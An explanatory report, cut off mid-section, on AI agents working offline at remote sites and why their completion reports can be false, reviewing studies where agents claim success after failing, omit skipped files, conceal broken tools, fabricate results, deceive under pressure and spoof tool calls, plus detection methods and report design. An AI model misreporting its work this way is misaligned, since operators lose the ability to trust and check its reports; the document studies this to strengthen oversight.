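# AI agents that work offline: false completion reports and tamper-evident local audit trails

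## Why a lost connection leaves an agent's reports unconfirmed

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. Some organizations run such agents, or plan to, on computers beside the equipment the agents act on, such as at a pumping station, on a ship or in a vehicle. The network link to these places can fail for seconds, hours or days. During an outage, the agent may keep working and mark tasks as complete, but nobody at the central office can check. When the link returns, the office has to find out which reports are true, and it depends heavily on whatever record survives at the site.

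An *edge agent* is an AI agent that runs on or near the equipment it acts on, rather than in a central data center. A *partition* is a period when the edge agent and the central system cannot exchange messages. A *completion report* is the agent's statement that a task, or a stated part of it, is done. A *false completion report* is one that contradicts the agent's actions or the resulting state of the equipment, whatever the agent intended.

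### What an edge agent consists of

*AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that run on small devices, describes an agent as a language model joined to a runtime, which is the controlling software. The runtime keeps the context (the text the model works from), selects and calls tools, and feeds each result into the next reasoning step. The model only produces text, which the runtime turns into commands. Standing instructions in the context specify which tools the agent may use and under what conditions.

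Tools are the programs the runtime can call. At a pumping station, one tool might close a valve, another read a pressure gauge and a third take a photograph. The agent also needs a local store for its instructions, recent readings and a log of its actions. The link carries work orders in and completion reports out. In some designs, it also carries every exchange between the runtime and the model.

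An agent often works on top of an older layer of control, which engineer Steve Yates describes in *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an opinion article for the US National Society of Professional Engineers. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer with fixed rules, can close a valve on a chemical reactor without central authorization, even when the network fails. An edge agent typically sends its commands to equipment of this sort, so knowing that the agent sent a command does not establish that the valve moved.

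### Where organizations use or propose edge agents

There is little evidence of real use. Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum*, screened 831 records and kept 45 studies of systems that spread language-model components across devices, site computers and the cloud. Researchers tested 29 of the 45 on physical hardware, mostly with small open models (under 8 billion parameters). Only two studies used production data, one on repair programs for company data pipelines and the other on routing requests within a cloud service. Neither involves equipment at a remote site.

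Cheap hardware can host such an agent, at least briefly. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded demonstration in which an agent repaired a deliberate division-by-zero error in its own code without losing its count. The agent then moved to a newly set-up Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The demonstration cost $0.13 in model usage and took under four minutes, so it leaves open whether such an agent would keep running for the months that, according to the paper, homes and factory floors require.

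The documented industrial case of an outage involves autonomous haul trucks, not language-model agents. Yates recounts a 2023 incident at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland, where the trucks lost contact with their central systems. An excavator operator lowered his bucket to the ground and left his cab. The connection returned while he was on his way back, and a truck started moving again, reversed and struck the excavator. Nobody was hurt, and the state's mines inspectorate investigated. Yates asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation, and whether anyone could reconstruct its decisions from verifiable evidence.

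Defense has the most products on offer. In July 2025, EdgeRunner AI released a public beta of an on-device assistant to US Department of Defense users, with versions for roles such as maintenance and logistics, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025). The assistant mostly answers questions, translates and summarizes, which is much less than an agent that operates machinery would do. Legion Intelligence says it demonstrated its own edge computer in military exercises, where it supported planning under contested communications, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026). *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a pilot program in the Pacific.

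In other settings, the sources are mainly proposals and builders' accounts. ExecutiveBiz's *Roopa Vasan* summarizes the case a director at the contractor Leidos made for putting AI directly on search-and-rescue platforms. *We ran a local LLM on a single-board computer* (Ermakov, 2026) describes building an offline assistant for humanitarian responders in disaster zones. For ships, researchers have proposed assistants that answer a crew's questions from manuals stored on board, because satellite links in mid-ocean are costly or absent. *AI Agents for Air-Gapped Industrial Environments* (Lee, 2026) argues for agents in factories that keep their networks closed for security. Unlike in a partition, a supervisor inside a closed factory may still be able to reach the agent and check its work even when the agent has no route to the internet.

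### Three set-ups, and what still works in a partition

How much an edge agent can do without a link depends mostly on where its model runs.

If the model runs on site, the agent keeps reading, choosing and acting when the connection drops. Seven of the systems that Moghaddam and colleagues mapped work this way. Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the edge-software company Scaleout, describes a similar plan for military equipment in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. A disconnected node keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections until a link returns. It receives no new instructions or outside information, and Hellander concedes that acting on incomplete or outdated information is risky. The local model will also usually be small, since edge hardware rarely has room for a larger one. To get around this limit,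 *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (2026) proposes that a large model write a compact program for the device to run locally. The program would keep running while the device was disconnected, but the large model could not revise it.

Yates also warns that a company can move the model to the site while the rules on what the agent may do, the logging, and the proof of what it decided stay in the cloud. If the connection drops, the agent keeps working without the systems meant to constrain and record it.

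Another set-up keeps the model in the cloud and puts only the tools on site. When the connection drops, the runtime can finish commands it has already received, and the logic controllers keep the plant within its safety limits, but no new reasoning takes place. According to *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026), a reasoning step that needs information from across the network cannot proceed until that information arrives. The work may not resume cleanly either. A model builds up temporary working data as it processes a conversation, and according to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), an outage can interrupt the session and force retries or a restart. If the link fails just after the model orders a valve to close, the valve may have closed, but the model never receives the result. A restarted session could then repeat the command or assume that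 it worked.

Some agents switch between a large cloud model and a smaller local one. Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), writing for Google Cloud, recommend this in *Disconnected but resilient*, with an on-site database to preserve the context when the smaller model takes over. Legion advertises the same ability. Such an agent can keep acting while disconnected, but only as well as the smaller model allows, and one task may pass through both models before the agent reports it done. How well the handover works on a bad link is largely unknown. Moghaddam and colleagues found only three studies on keeping an agent's state or reachability intact as conditions change, and none tested an intermittent connection.

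### Why more acknowledgements do not produce certainty

When messages can get lost, having the agent report and the central system acknowledge is not enough to ensure that both sides know where they stand. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) present the classic computer science argument for this as a story about two generals.

Two generals have their divisions on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

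1. General A sends "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether the message arrived, so A will not attack yet.
2. General B receives it and sends an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for this, and cannot tell whether it arrived, so B will not attack yet.
3. A receives the acknowledgement and sends an acknowledgement of that. Now A is the one who cannot tell whether the latest message got through.

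Each further message only changes which general is left unsure. No finite number of messages is enough, which can be proved by induction. With no messages delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so a coordinated attack is impossible. If *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough, whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack too, even if that message never arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

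An edge agent that sends "valve closed" and receives no reply cannot tell whether the report was lost or the report arrived and the acknowledgement was lost.

The result has limited bearing on completion reports, which do not require two parties to act at the same instant. The central system receives the report if a single message gets through. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker forms of agreement, such as coordination that both sides reach eventually, can remain possible when full certainty is not. Resending until an acknowledgement arrives is a sensible policy and will deliver the reports once the link is stable.

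A delivered report can still be false. Under the paper's main definition of knowledge, a processor *i* knows a fact φ, written *K<sub>i</sub>*φ, only if φ holds in every possible situation that *i* cannot distinguish from the present one. Suppose a central system has received "valve closed" and nothing else. If the agent could have sent the same words with the valve open, the central system knows that the agent reported a closed valve, but not that the valve is closed. Further acknowledgements do not change this, because they concern the message and add no information about the valve.

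### Staying available or staying consistent

A system must also choose how to behave during a partition. Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002) that a system cannot guarantee both availability and consistency when the network may lose messages. Availability means that every request to a working computer gets a response. Consistency, in their strict sense, means that the system behaves like a single computer handling one operation at a time, so anyone who reads a value after a change sees that change or a later one.

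The proof assumes that the computers are split into two groups and that every message between the groups is lost. If someone changes a stored value in one group, availability requires that the change complete. If someone then reads the value in the other group, availability requires an answer there too. The second group has not received the change, so it can only return the old value, which violates consistency. Gilbert and Lynch also prove a version in which every computer can measure elapsed time.

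For an edge agent, the stored value might be the position of a valve. If the agent closes the valve during a partition, the central display keeps showing "open" or shows nothing. The central office may also cancel a work order that the agent then carries out because the cancellation hasn't reached it. The operator must either stop the agent until the link returns, to keep the two sides consistent, or keep the water flowing and accept that the two sides will have different records of the station for a while.

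Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise. In one of their algorithms, a computer that gets no reply from the central node within a set time tells its user that the operation succeeded anyway, and keeps trying to pass the change on. If messages then flow without loss for long enough, the two sides converge. During the gap, the user has a confirmation that the central node has no record of. The same is true of a completion report that an agent writes during a partition. The theorem concerns stored data, which software can correct later, but an agent may also take physical actions that can't be undone, such as sending water down the wrong pipe.

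### Four faults, of which one is tampering

When a completion report disagrees with the state of the site, such as a report that a valve is closed when it is open, quite different things may have gone wrong.

- The agent never attempted the task. It sent no command and reported the valve closed regardless.
- The agent sent the command, but the command had no effect. The valve was stuck, say, or its motor had no power.
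- The report was true and then went out of date. The valve closed at ten o'clock and a technician opened it again at noon, before the report reached anyone.
- Someone or something changed the record afterwards. The agent logged a failure, and a later edit turned it into a success.

Only changing an existing record counts as tampering, and the best-known techniques for protecting records deal only with tampering. A *tamper-evident* record makes later changes detectable. It does not prevent them, and it does not show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. If the agent logs "valve closed" without having touched the valve, a tamper-evident record will preserve the false entry.

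Those techniques use three basic tools. A *log* is a file where a program adds an entry for each event, usually with the time. An ordinary log has no built-in protection, so anyone with permission to write to the file may be able to alter or delete old entries.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same string. If the procedure is sound, any change to the data will in practice give a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct other data that gives the original string.

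A *digital signature* is a value computed from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly that message, but it is no evidence that the message is true.

### Twenty work orders at a pumping station

Suppose an edge agent looks after a water-pumping station, and its model, tools and local store are all on a computer at the site. The central system has sent it 20 work orders. Eighteen are valve operations, which should change the station's state, and two are visual inspections, which only produce an observation.

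Then the link fails and stays down for six hours. The agent has everything it needs to keep working, so it does. During the outage, the central system receives no readings from the station and can't withdraw orders or check their status. When the link returns, the agent reports all 20 orders complete. At that point, the central system has those reports, its own list of orders, and the station's readings from before the outage.

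## Estimating how many completion reports will be false

When the link to the pumping station returns, the central office has 20 reports of completed tasks and no readings from the past six hours. Before sending anyone to look, staff would want to know how many of the 20 reports are likely to be false. Researchers have measured rates of false reports for connected agents doing computer work, such as customer service, file review and document retrieval. Those measurements show what the rate depends on, but not what it would be for valves and pumps.

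Most studies measure how often agents claim success after failing a task. The office needs to know what share of success reports are false. These two rates can differ widely. For example, an agent that rarely fails will send mostly true success reports even if it misreports half of its failures.

### Converting failure rates into report rates

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) contains enough data to convert one figure into the other. Its main dataset is 9,876 recorded runs from the public results of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The runs cover eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the state the task called for, so what the agent says doesn't affect whether it passes. The agents succeeded in 8,146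 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani used text patterns to sort the failed runs by the agent's closing message. Some patterns matched claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed". Others matched admissions of failure or hand-offs, such as "unable to process" or "transferred to a human". Advani counted a run as a false success if the message had a claim but no admission or hand-off (616 runs), and as an honest failure if it had an admission or hand-off but no claim (753 runs). Advani labeled the other 361 runs ambiguous because they had both or neither. A human reviewer checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

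In the airline tasks, about 177 of the 393 failures (45%) were false successes. The agents truly succeeded in another 1,404 runs. If they reported success in all of those runs too, 177 of the 1,581 success reports, or 11%, would have been false. The same calculation for the retail tasks gives 12%.

The real share could be higher. Some true successes may have ended without a clear claim, which would leave fewer true reports. The customer may also have taken some ambiguous failures for successes. Counting all of the airline tasks' ambiguous failures (about 67) as success reports raises the share to 15%.

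The calculation works for any agent. If an agent completes a fraction *s* of its tasks and reports a fraction *f* of its failures as successes, then:

share of success reports that are false = (1 − *s*)*f* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

For the airline tasks, *s* is 0.78 and *f* is 0.45, so about 11% of success reports are false. If a smaller model running on site completed only half of such tasks and misreported its failures just as often, that share would rise to 31%. If it completed 30% of the tasks, about half of its success reports would be false. An operator therefore needs to know both how often the agent fails at the work in question and how often it reports those failures as successes.

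Advani's second dataset shows how high the share of false success reports can be when agents fail often. It comes from AppWorld, a test in which coding agents handle email, payments, shopping and similar apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, and separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" every time they finished. The two designs completed only about a quarter of the tasks on which they wrote a status. They wrote "success" on 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a written status, and 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are far too old for the rate to apply to a current agent.

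### The telecom tasks, where false successes were rare

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, only 15 of 442 failures were false successes. There were 3,608 true successes, so 0.4% of success reports were false, compared with 11% in the airline tasks.

Only the agent could change the system in the airline and retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer also had access and could check its state independently. Advani suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the customer's presence may have reduced false claims.

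The comparison can't show that the second party caused the difference. There is only one domain of this kind, and it differs from the others in more than who can see the state. The work is different, and the agents succeeded in 89% of runs, against 78% for the airline. Advani's patterns also count a hand-off to a human as an honest failure, so a domain where agents hand over more hard cases would look more honest for that reason alone. The ambiguous cases also matter more here. Counting all of them (about 80 runs) as success reports would raise the telecom share to 2.6%, still well below the airline's 15% on the same basis.

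If Advani's hypothesis is right, a partition removes what keeps reports honest, because the central office is usually the second party. A sensor or controller at the site that the agent cannot overwrite might also keep reports honest, but the telecom result doesn't test that. A simulated customer can contradict the agent during the conversation, whereas a sensor log usually can't expose a false report until someone reads it.

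### Long jobs that agents leave unfinished

An agent with a long list of tasks, such as the pumping station's agent with its 20 orders, can do some of them and report that it did them all, even when nothing prevents it from finishing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a test called OverclaimBench. Agents had to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief that included how they had scoped the review. The five scenarios were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. The agents had working tools, and nobody put pressure on them. Each of the 12 models did 20 runs of each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs in total.

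The researchers used the recorded transcript of each run as the ground truth. For every file, they had identified the lines that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in anything a tool returned to the agent, which is a lenient standard. A language model then read the agent's final report alongside the list of untouched files. It classified the report as an *admission* if the agent disclosed that it had skipped files, an *omission* if it didn't mention the gap, or an *explicit overclaim* if it claimed to have read everything.

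Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports from those 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% explicit overclaims and 27.5% omissions. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full.

Reports that mislead by omission can be harder to catch, because every statement in them may be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. At a pumping station, a report that an agent "sent commands to all 18 valves" could mislead a reader in the same way.

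Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as a switched-off fraud alarm. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58% of the defects they could have found, while agents that touched every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

Four of the models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Between 65% and 85% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, about the same as for the proprietary models. Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, is probably the easiest of the four to fit on a site computer. It touched every file in 43 of 100 runs, more than most of the proprietary models, and 82% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. However, Smyth and colleagues accessed all four through commercial servers, and the choice of server seemed to matter.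 DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects on one company's servers and 42% on another's. Results could differ again on a station's own hardware, and a station might have to use a smaller model than any of these.

In another 1,200 runs with six of the proprietary models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to pass parts of the review to helper agents. With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell by about a third, from roughly 276 to 183, because the agents got more of the work done.

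The table below presents the results from Advani and from Smyth and colleagues in comparable terms. For file review, a report counts as a success report if the agent touched every file, claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap in its coverage. All figures except those in the AppWorld row are calculated as if agents reported success whenever they succeeded.

| Type of work | Success reports | False or misleading | Share |
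|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 1,581 | 177 | 11% |
| Retail customer service | 3,558 | 424 | 12% |
| Telecom customer service | 3,623 | 15 | 0.4% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld, older models) | 2,014 | 1,425 | 71% |
| File review | 988 | 622 | 63% |

The rows use different standards. The customer-service and app figures depend on the final state of a database, while the file-review figure depends on whether the agent did the reading, even if its conclusions were right. Smyth and colleagues chose large, awkward collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. The spread from 0.4% to 71% still shows that there is no standard rate of false reports that an operator could apply to a new kind of work.

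### Broken tools and readers who cannot check

Two more studies tested conditions closer to a partition. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not properly complete because the researchers had disabled a tool or withheld necessary information. The instructions did not mention this or encourage the agents to invent anything.

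When the tool for reading a file did not work, the agents answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of runs on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but lacked the information needed, they did so in 76% of runs on average. In another version, the right file was unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name was beside it. The agents answered from the wrong file without saying so in 54% of runs. An agent at a pumping station might similarly read the gauge of a neighboring valve when the right one doesn't respond. Some agents fabricated a file when they were asked to download one but had no download tool, and report design has to address this problem.

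These percentages correspond to *f* in the formula, because every task was set up to fail. They don't measure how often tools fail at a real site. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be more candid about such failures. When the file to download did not exist, GPT-5 always reported the problem. When the download tool was missing, it failed to report that in 72.5% of runs.

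Guo and colleagues retested three of the most deceptive models with changed instructions. Telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the average rate of concealment from 75% to 35%. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, cut it from 90% to about 58%. Operators tend to like fixed formats because software can read them, but a form that accepts only a result could cause false reports.

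*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair have the same facts, tools and files. The neutral version has routine instructions, and the induced version adds a passage that creates pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict between goals. A language model compared each agent's report with the information the agent had. Its verdicts matched the combined judgment of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

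In tasks where agents used tools and reported the results, the average deception rate rose from about 10% in the neutral version to 51% in the induced version. In long tasks, where agents had to revise earlier records as new facts arrived, it rose from about 31% to 87%. Good behavior in the neutral version was a poor predictor of behavior in the induced version. For example, Grok 4.5's deception rate in the long tasks rose from 3% to almost 100%.

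One of the tool tasks closely resembles a partition. An agent that keeps maintenance records for an aircraft has to download an inspection document before reporting whether the aircraft's release is verified, but the download fails with an error. In both versions of the task, the person who receives the report can't see the agent's files or logs. The induced version adds only one sentence, which points out that users cannot review the files and tells the agent to return the download location.

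The difference between the versions therefore measures the effect of that sentence, and the lack of oversight is the same in both. The neutral rates are the better guide for a station that loses its link while working through routine orders. The induced rates apply if the orders pressure the agent, for example by telling it that nobody will accept an incomplete list. Xu and colleagues found that incentives had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models in the tool tasks, while threats and deadlines had the weakest effect on all but the two DeepSeek models.

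The 10% neutral rate is much lower than the 62.5% that Guo and colleagues found with a broken reading tool, but the gap can't be attributed to more honest models alone. Xu and colleagues injected tool failures into only some of their tasks, and the two studies used different instructions and definitions.

AI companies now track this behavior too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (the safety reports that accompany a release) include a score for false completion claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. It also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows standing instructions to assert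 things it knows to be false. This weakness would matter at a remote site, where an edge agent runs on standing instructions that its operator may not revisit for months. Before using a score from a system card, an operator would need to know whether it counts false claims per failure, per report or per task.

### Whether another model can find the false reports

The central office might have another language model read the agent's record and pick out the false reports. Advani tested this with five models as judges, on about 295 tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

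The best judge result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Telling the judges to use a checklist or work step by step did not help much, and giving them the official task specification, with its list of expected actions, did not help either. The judges seemed to respond to confident language. They rated runs that ended with a claim of completion as more successful than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever had happened. All five judge models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

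Simple statistical classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs in the agent's messages and learn which ones occur with false success. On tasks they had not seen in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. An operator who used one to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. A classifier takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so it could run on the station's own computer.

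Examples to train the classifier are hard to get. A classifier trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to around 0.8. A new pumping-station agent would have no such examples until someone had checked many of its reports by hand.

Advani also gives AppWorld results, with 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the classifier, but these are less relevant than they look because the test compared false successes with admitted failures and left out true successes. Both groups had failed, so a judge that correctly marked every run as a failure would score about 0.5. The agent's own status field already separates the two groups, so an operator wouldn't need a classifier for that.

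Other researchers report better results with language-model judges. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that its judge could generally identify cases where an agent claimed success but its tool calls showed otherwise. In one case, the agent had not attached the staff handbook to a new employee's welcome email. A missing step like this may be easier to detect than a wrong one, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The judge in OverclaimBench gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of the runs it re-examined. Its task was easier than that of Advani's judges because software had already identified which files the agent had skipped.

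During a partition, the only model available to check the agent's work may be its own. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports a test on 288 snapshots of tasks with deliberately inserted faults. A self-check wrongly accepted 252 of them as complete. A separate critic that read the full record wrongly accepted 56, but it also rejected 18 of 36 tasks that had no fault. At a pumping station, such a critic would catch most false reports but also send a technician out for many true ones.

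### Mistakes and deception

The rates in these studies don't depend on whether the agent intended to deceive, although two of the titles include "deception" or "deceivers." Smyth and colleagues check only whether a report contradicts the agent's own transcript, and Guo and colleagues compare the report with what happened. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed and make sure that the agent has seen the relevant facts. This rules out simple ignorance, but carelessness and habit remain possible explanations.

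Some false reports occur because the agent could not see what was happening. *RECEIPT* (2026) compared ways of connecting a coding agent to the programs it runs, and one called closed input led to the most false completion claims across five models. With the same models, adding a component that improved what the agent could observe reduced the false claims by 73.5%.

In other cases, the agent had the evidence but reported something else. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. They suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. Similarly, an agent that closes a valve might report the pressure it expected even though the gauge showed a different one. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length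 before answering, misreported 79% of its failures, the highest rate in the tau2-bench data. In its reasoning, the model tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Training may also reward convincing reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. The company responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 94% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

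The remedy depends on the cause of the false report. A better sensor helps an agent that couldn't see the valve, but it does much less for one that would have reported the valve closed regardless, unless someone else can read the sensor too. Similarly, the agent's transcript is useful as evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigation found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

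### What to expect from the pumping station

Advani, Smyth and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all studied connected agents doing software tasks. None tested an agent during a real network outage or one that operated physical equipment.

Parts of their tests resemble a partition. An edge agent may find that a tool or a piece of information is missing, as in the tasks Guo and colleagues designed. Nobody can check its work at the time, as in the aircraft maintenance example. It may also have a long, repetitive list to get through. These similarities are a reason to expect some false reports at the station, but no study compared an agent's reports with the link up and the link down, so there is no reason here to expect more than the same agent would send on a normal day.

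Physical work could raise or lower the rate of false reports. Closing a valve is simpler than rebooking a flight, and an agent that rarely fails has little to misreport. But the broken tools in the tests by Xu and colleagues always returned a clear error message. A stuck valve may produce no error, and then even an honest agent will report it closed. Studies of how agents handle error messages leave out these cases, so a station would have to add its own equipment failure rate.

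With those reservations, the formula gives the office a range to plan for. At the airline rate of 11%, about two of the 20 reports would be false. If the local model completed only half of its orders and misreported 45% of its failures, about six would be false. At the telecom rate, the office would get about one false report every 12 outages of this size.

False reports may also cluster in the same outage. If each of the 20 reports had an independent 11% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false report would be 91%. But a single fault, such as a valve-control tool that stopped working in the second hour, could make every later report false. The office might see no false reports in most outages and a dozen in one, with the same average over the year, so a low average from earlier outages is weak evidence that the next one will have few.

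The 18 valve operations and the two visual inspections also need different estimates. When the link returns, the office can check a valve report by reading the valve's position, if the valve has a working sensor and nobody has moved it since. An inspection leaves only the agent's account and perhaps a photograph. The closest match in these studies is the file review, in which the agents also had to look at things and describe what they found. In that task, 63% of the apparently complete reports were misleading. That rate is too high to apply directly, because it comes from much longer jobs than inspecting a pump, but the office has more reason to doubt the two inspection reports than any of the valve reports.

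## Designing completion reports that state only what is known

An agent can send a false report without inventing anything. Suppose one of the pumping station's 18 valve orders is to close valve 7. The agent's tool for that valve adds each command to a queue, and the valve's controller collects commands from the queue when it is ready. The link fails at 10:00, and the agent reaches this order at 10:40.

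1. The agent calls the tool to close valve 7.
2. The tool adds the command to the queue and returns "ok".
3. The agent takes "ok" to mean that the valve closed and reports the order complete.
4. The controller has lost power and never collects the command, so the valve stays open.

The "ok" correctly indicated that the queue had accepted the command, but the agent based a false statement about the valve on it.

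*AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on what agents have the authority to do, has separate test tasks for queuing a job and completing it. One task only requires the agent to add a job to a paused queue and confirm that the entry is there. Another requires the job to run and produce its result before a deadline, so acceptance by the queue is not enough. A work order for a valve is like the second task, and the agent should not report it as complete just because the queue has accepted it.

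Coding agents make similar mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) locates the problem in the gap between what an agent actually did and the broader outcome its report claims. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and cut the output down to a line showing that it had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds, but not whether they passed. The paper recommends that reports state what the agent's actions establish, though it leaves open whether such reports would change readers' decisions.

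### Failures that a tool signals and failures that it does not

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model reports when its tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company systems, such as bank accounts, stock records and sensors, each asking for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The model had to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying did not help.

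A larger model then judged the responses. It counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's reply did not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as an invented policy. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. It excludes the other 336 because the model could truthfully say that the tool did not offer the information, and the judge could mistake that for a false excuse.

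Under a short prompt like one a company might deploy, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. A failure is *signaled* if the tool's reply has the status "error", and *unsignaled* if the status is "ok" but the reply contains no usable value. Whether the failure was signaled accounted for almost all of the variation.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0% |
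| Timeout | error | 0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | ok | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |

Only one of the model's 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be wrong, so an operator can't rely on cautious wording to identify doubtful reports.

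Sethi and colleagues then added a prompt instruction that listed what counts as a failure and required the model to write a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The dishonest share fell to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to check the tool's reply, without giving it a way to declare failure, helped less and left 4.5% to 6.5% of responses dishonest. This fits what Guo and colleagues found when they removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, so a report form needs a field for declaring failure.

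Sethi and colleagues audited nine agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and found that none includes instructions for the model to follow when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the standard prompts of three of them reduced dishonest responses to between 3.6% and 6.1%, but did not eliminate them.

These figures come mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Three other models showed the same pattern without the status line, but they were not tested with it. The smaller ones were dishonest more often, which is a concern for a station that can only run a small model. All the tests used broken tools, so nobody knows how often the line would read "FAILED" when the tool had worked.

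The tasks involved looking up values, and physical actions may be harder to report on. A model can detect that a value is missing or unreadable, but the queue's "ok" for valve 7 gives no sign that anything is missing. A status line may therefore not help unless the model has some way to determine that "ok" only means "queued".

A better remedy for valve 7 would be to change the tool to return "queued". Sethi and colleagues predict that making tools signal their failures would reduce dishonesty without any change to the model, but they have not tested this. One of the comparison methods in *RECEIPT* is similar. It checks each tool result against rules drawn from earlier successful runs and, if a result breaks a rule, adds a notice naming the problem. At the station, one rule might be that a valve's position sensor must read "closed" within two minutes of a close command.

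### Five states that a report can claim

A report can replace "complete" with the furthest point that the evidence supports. For a command to a device, there are five useful states.

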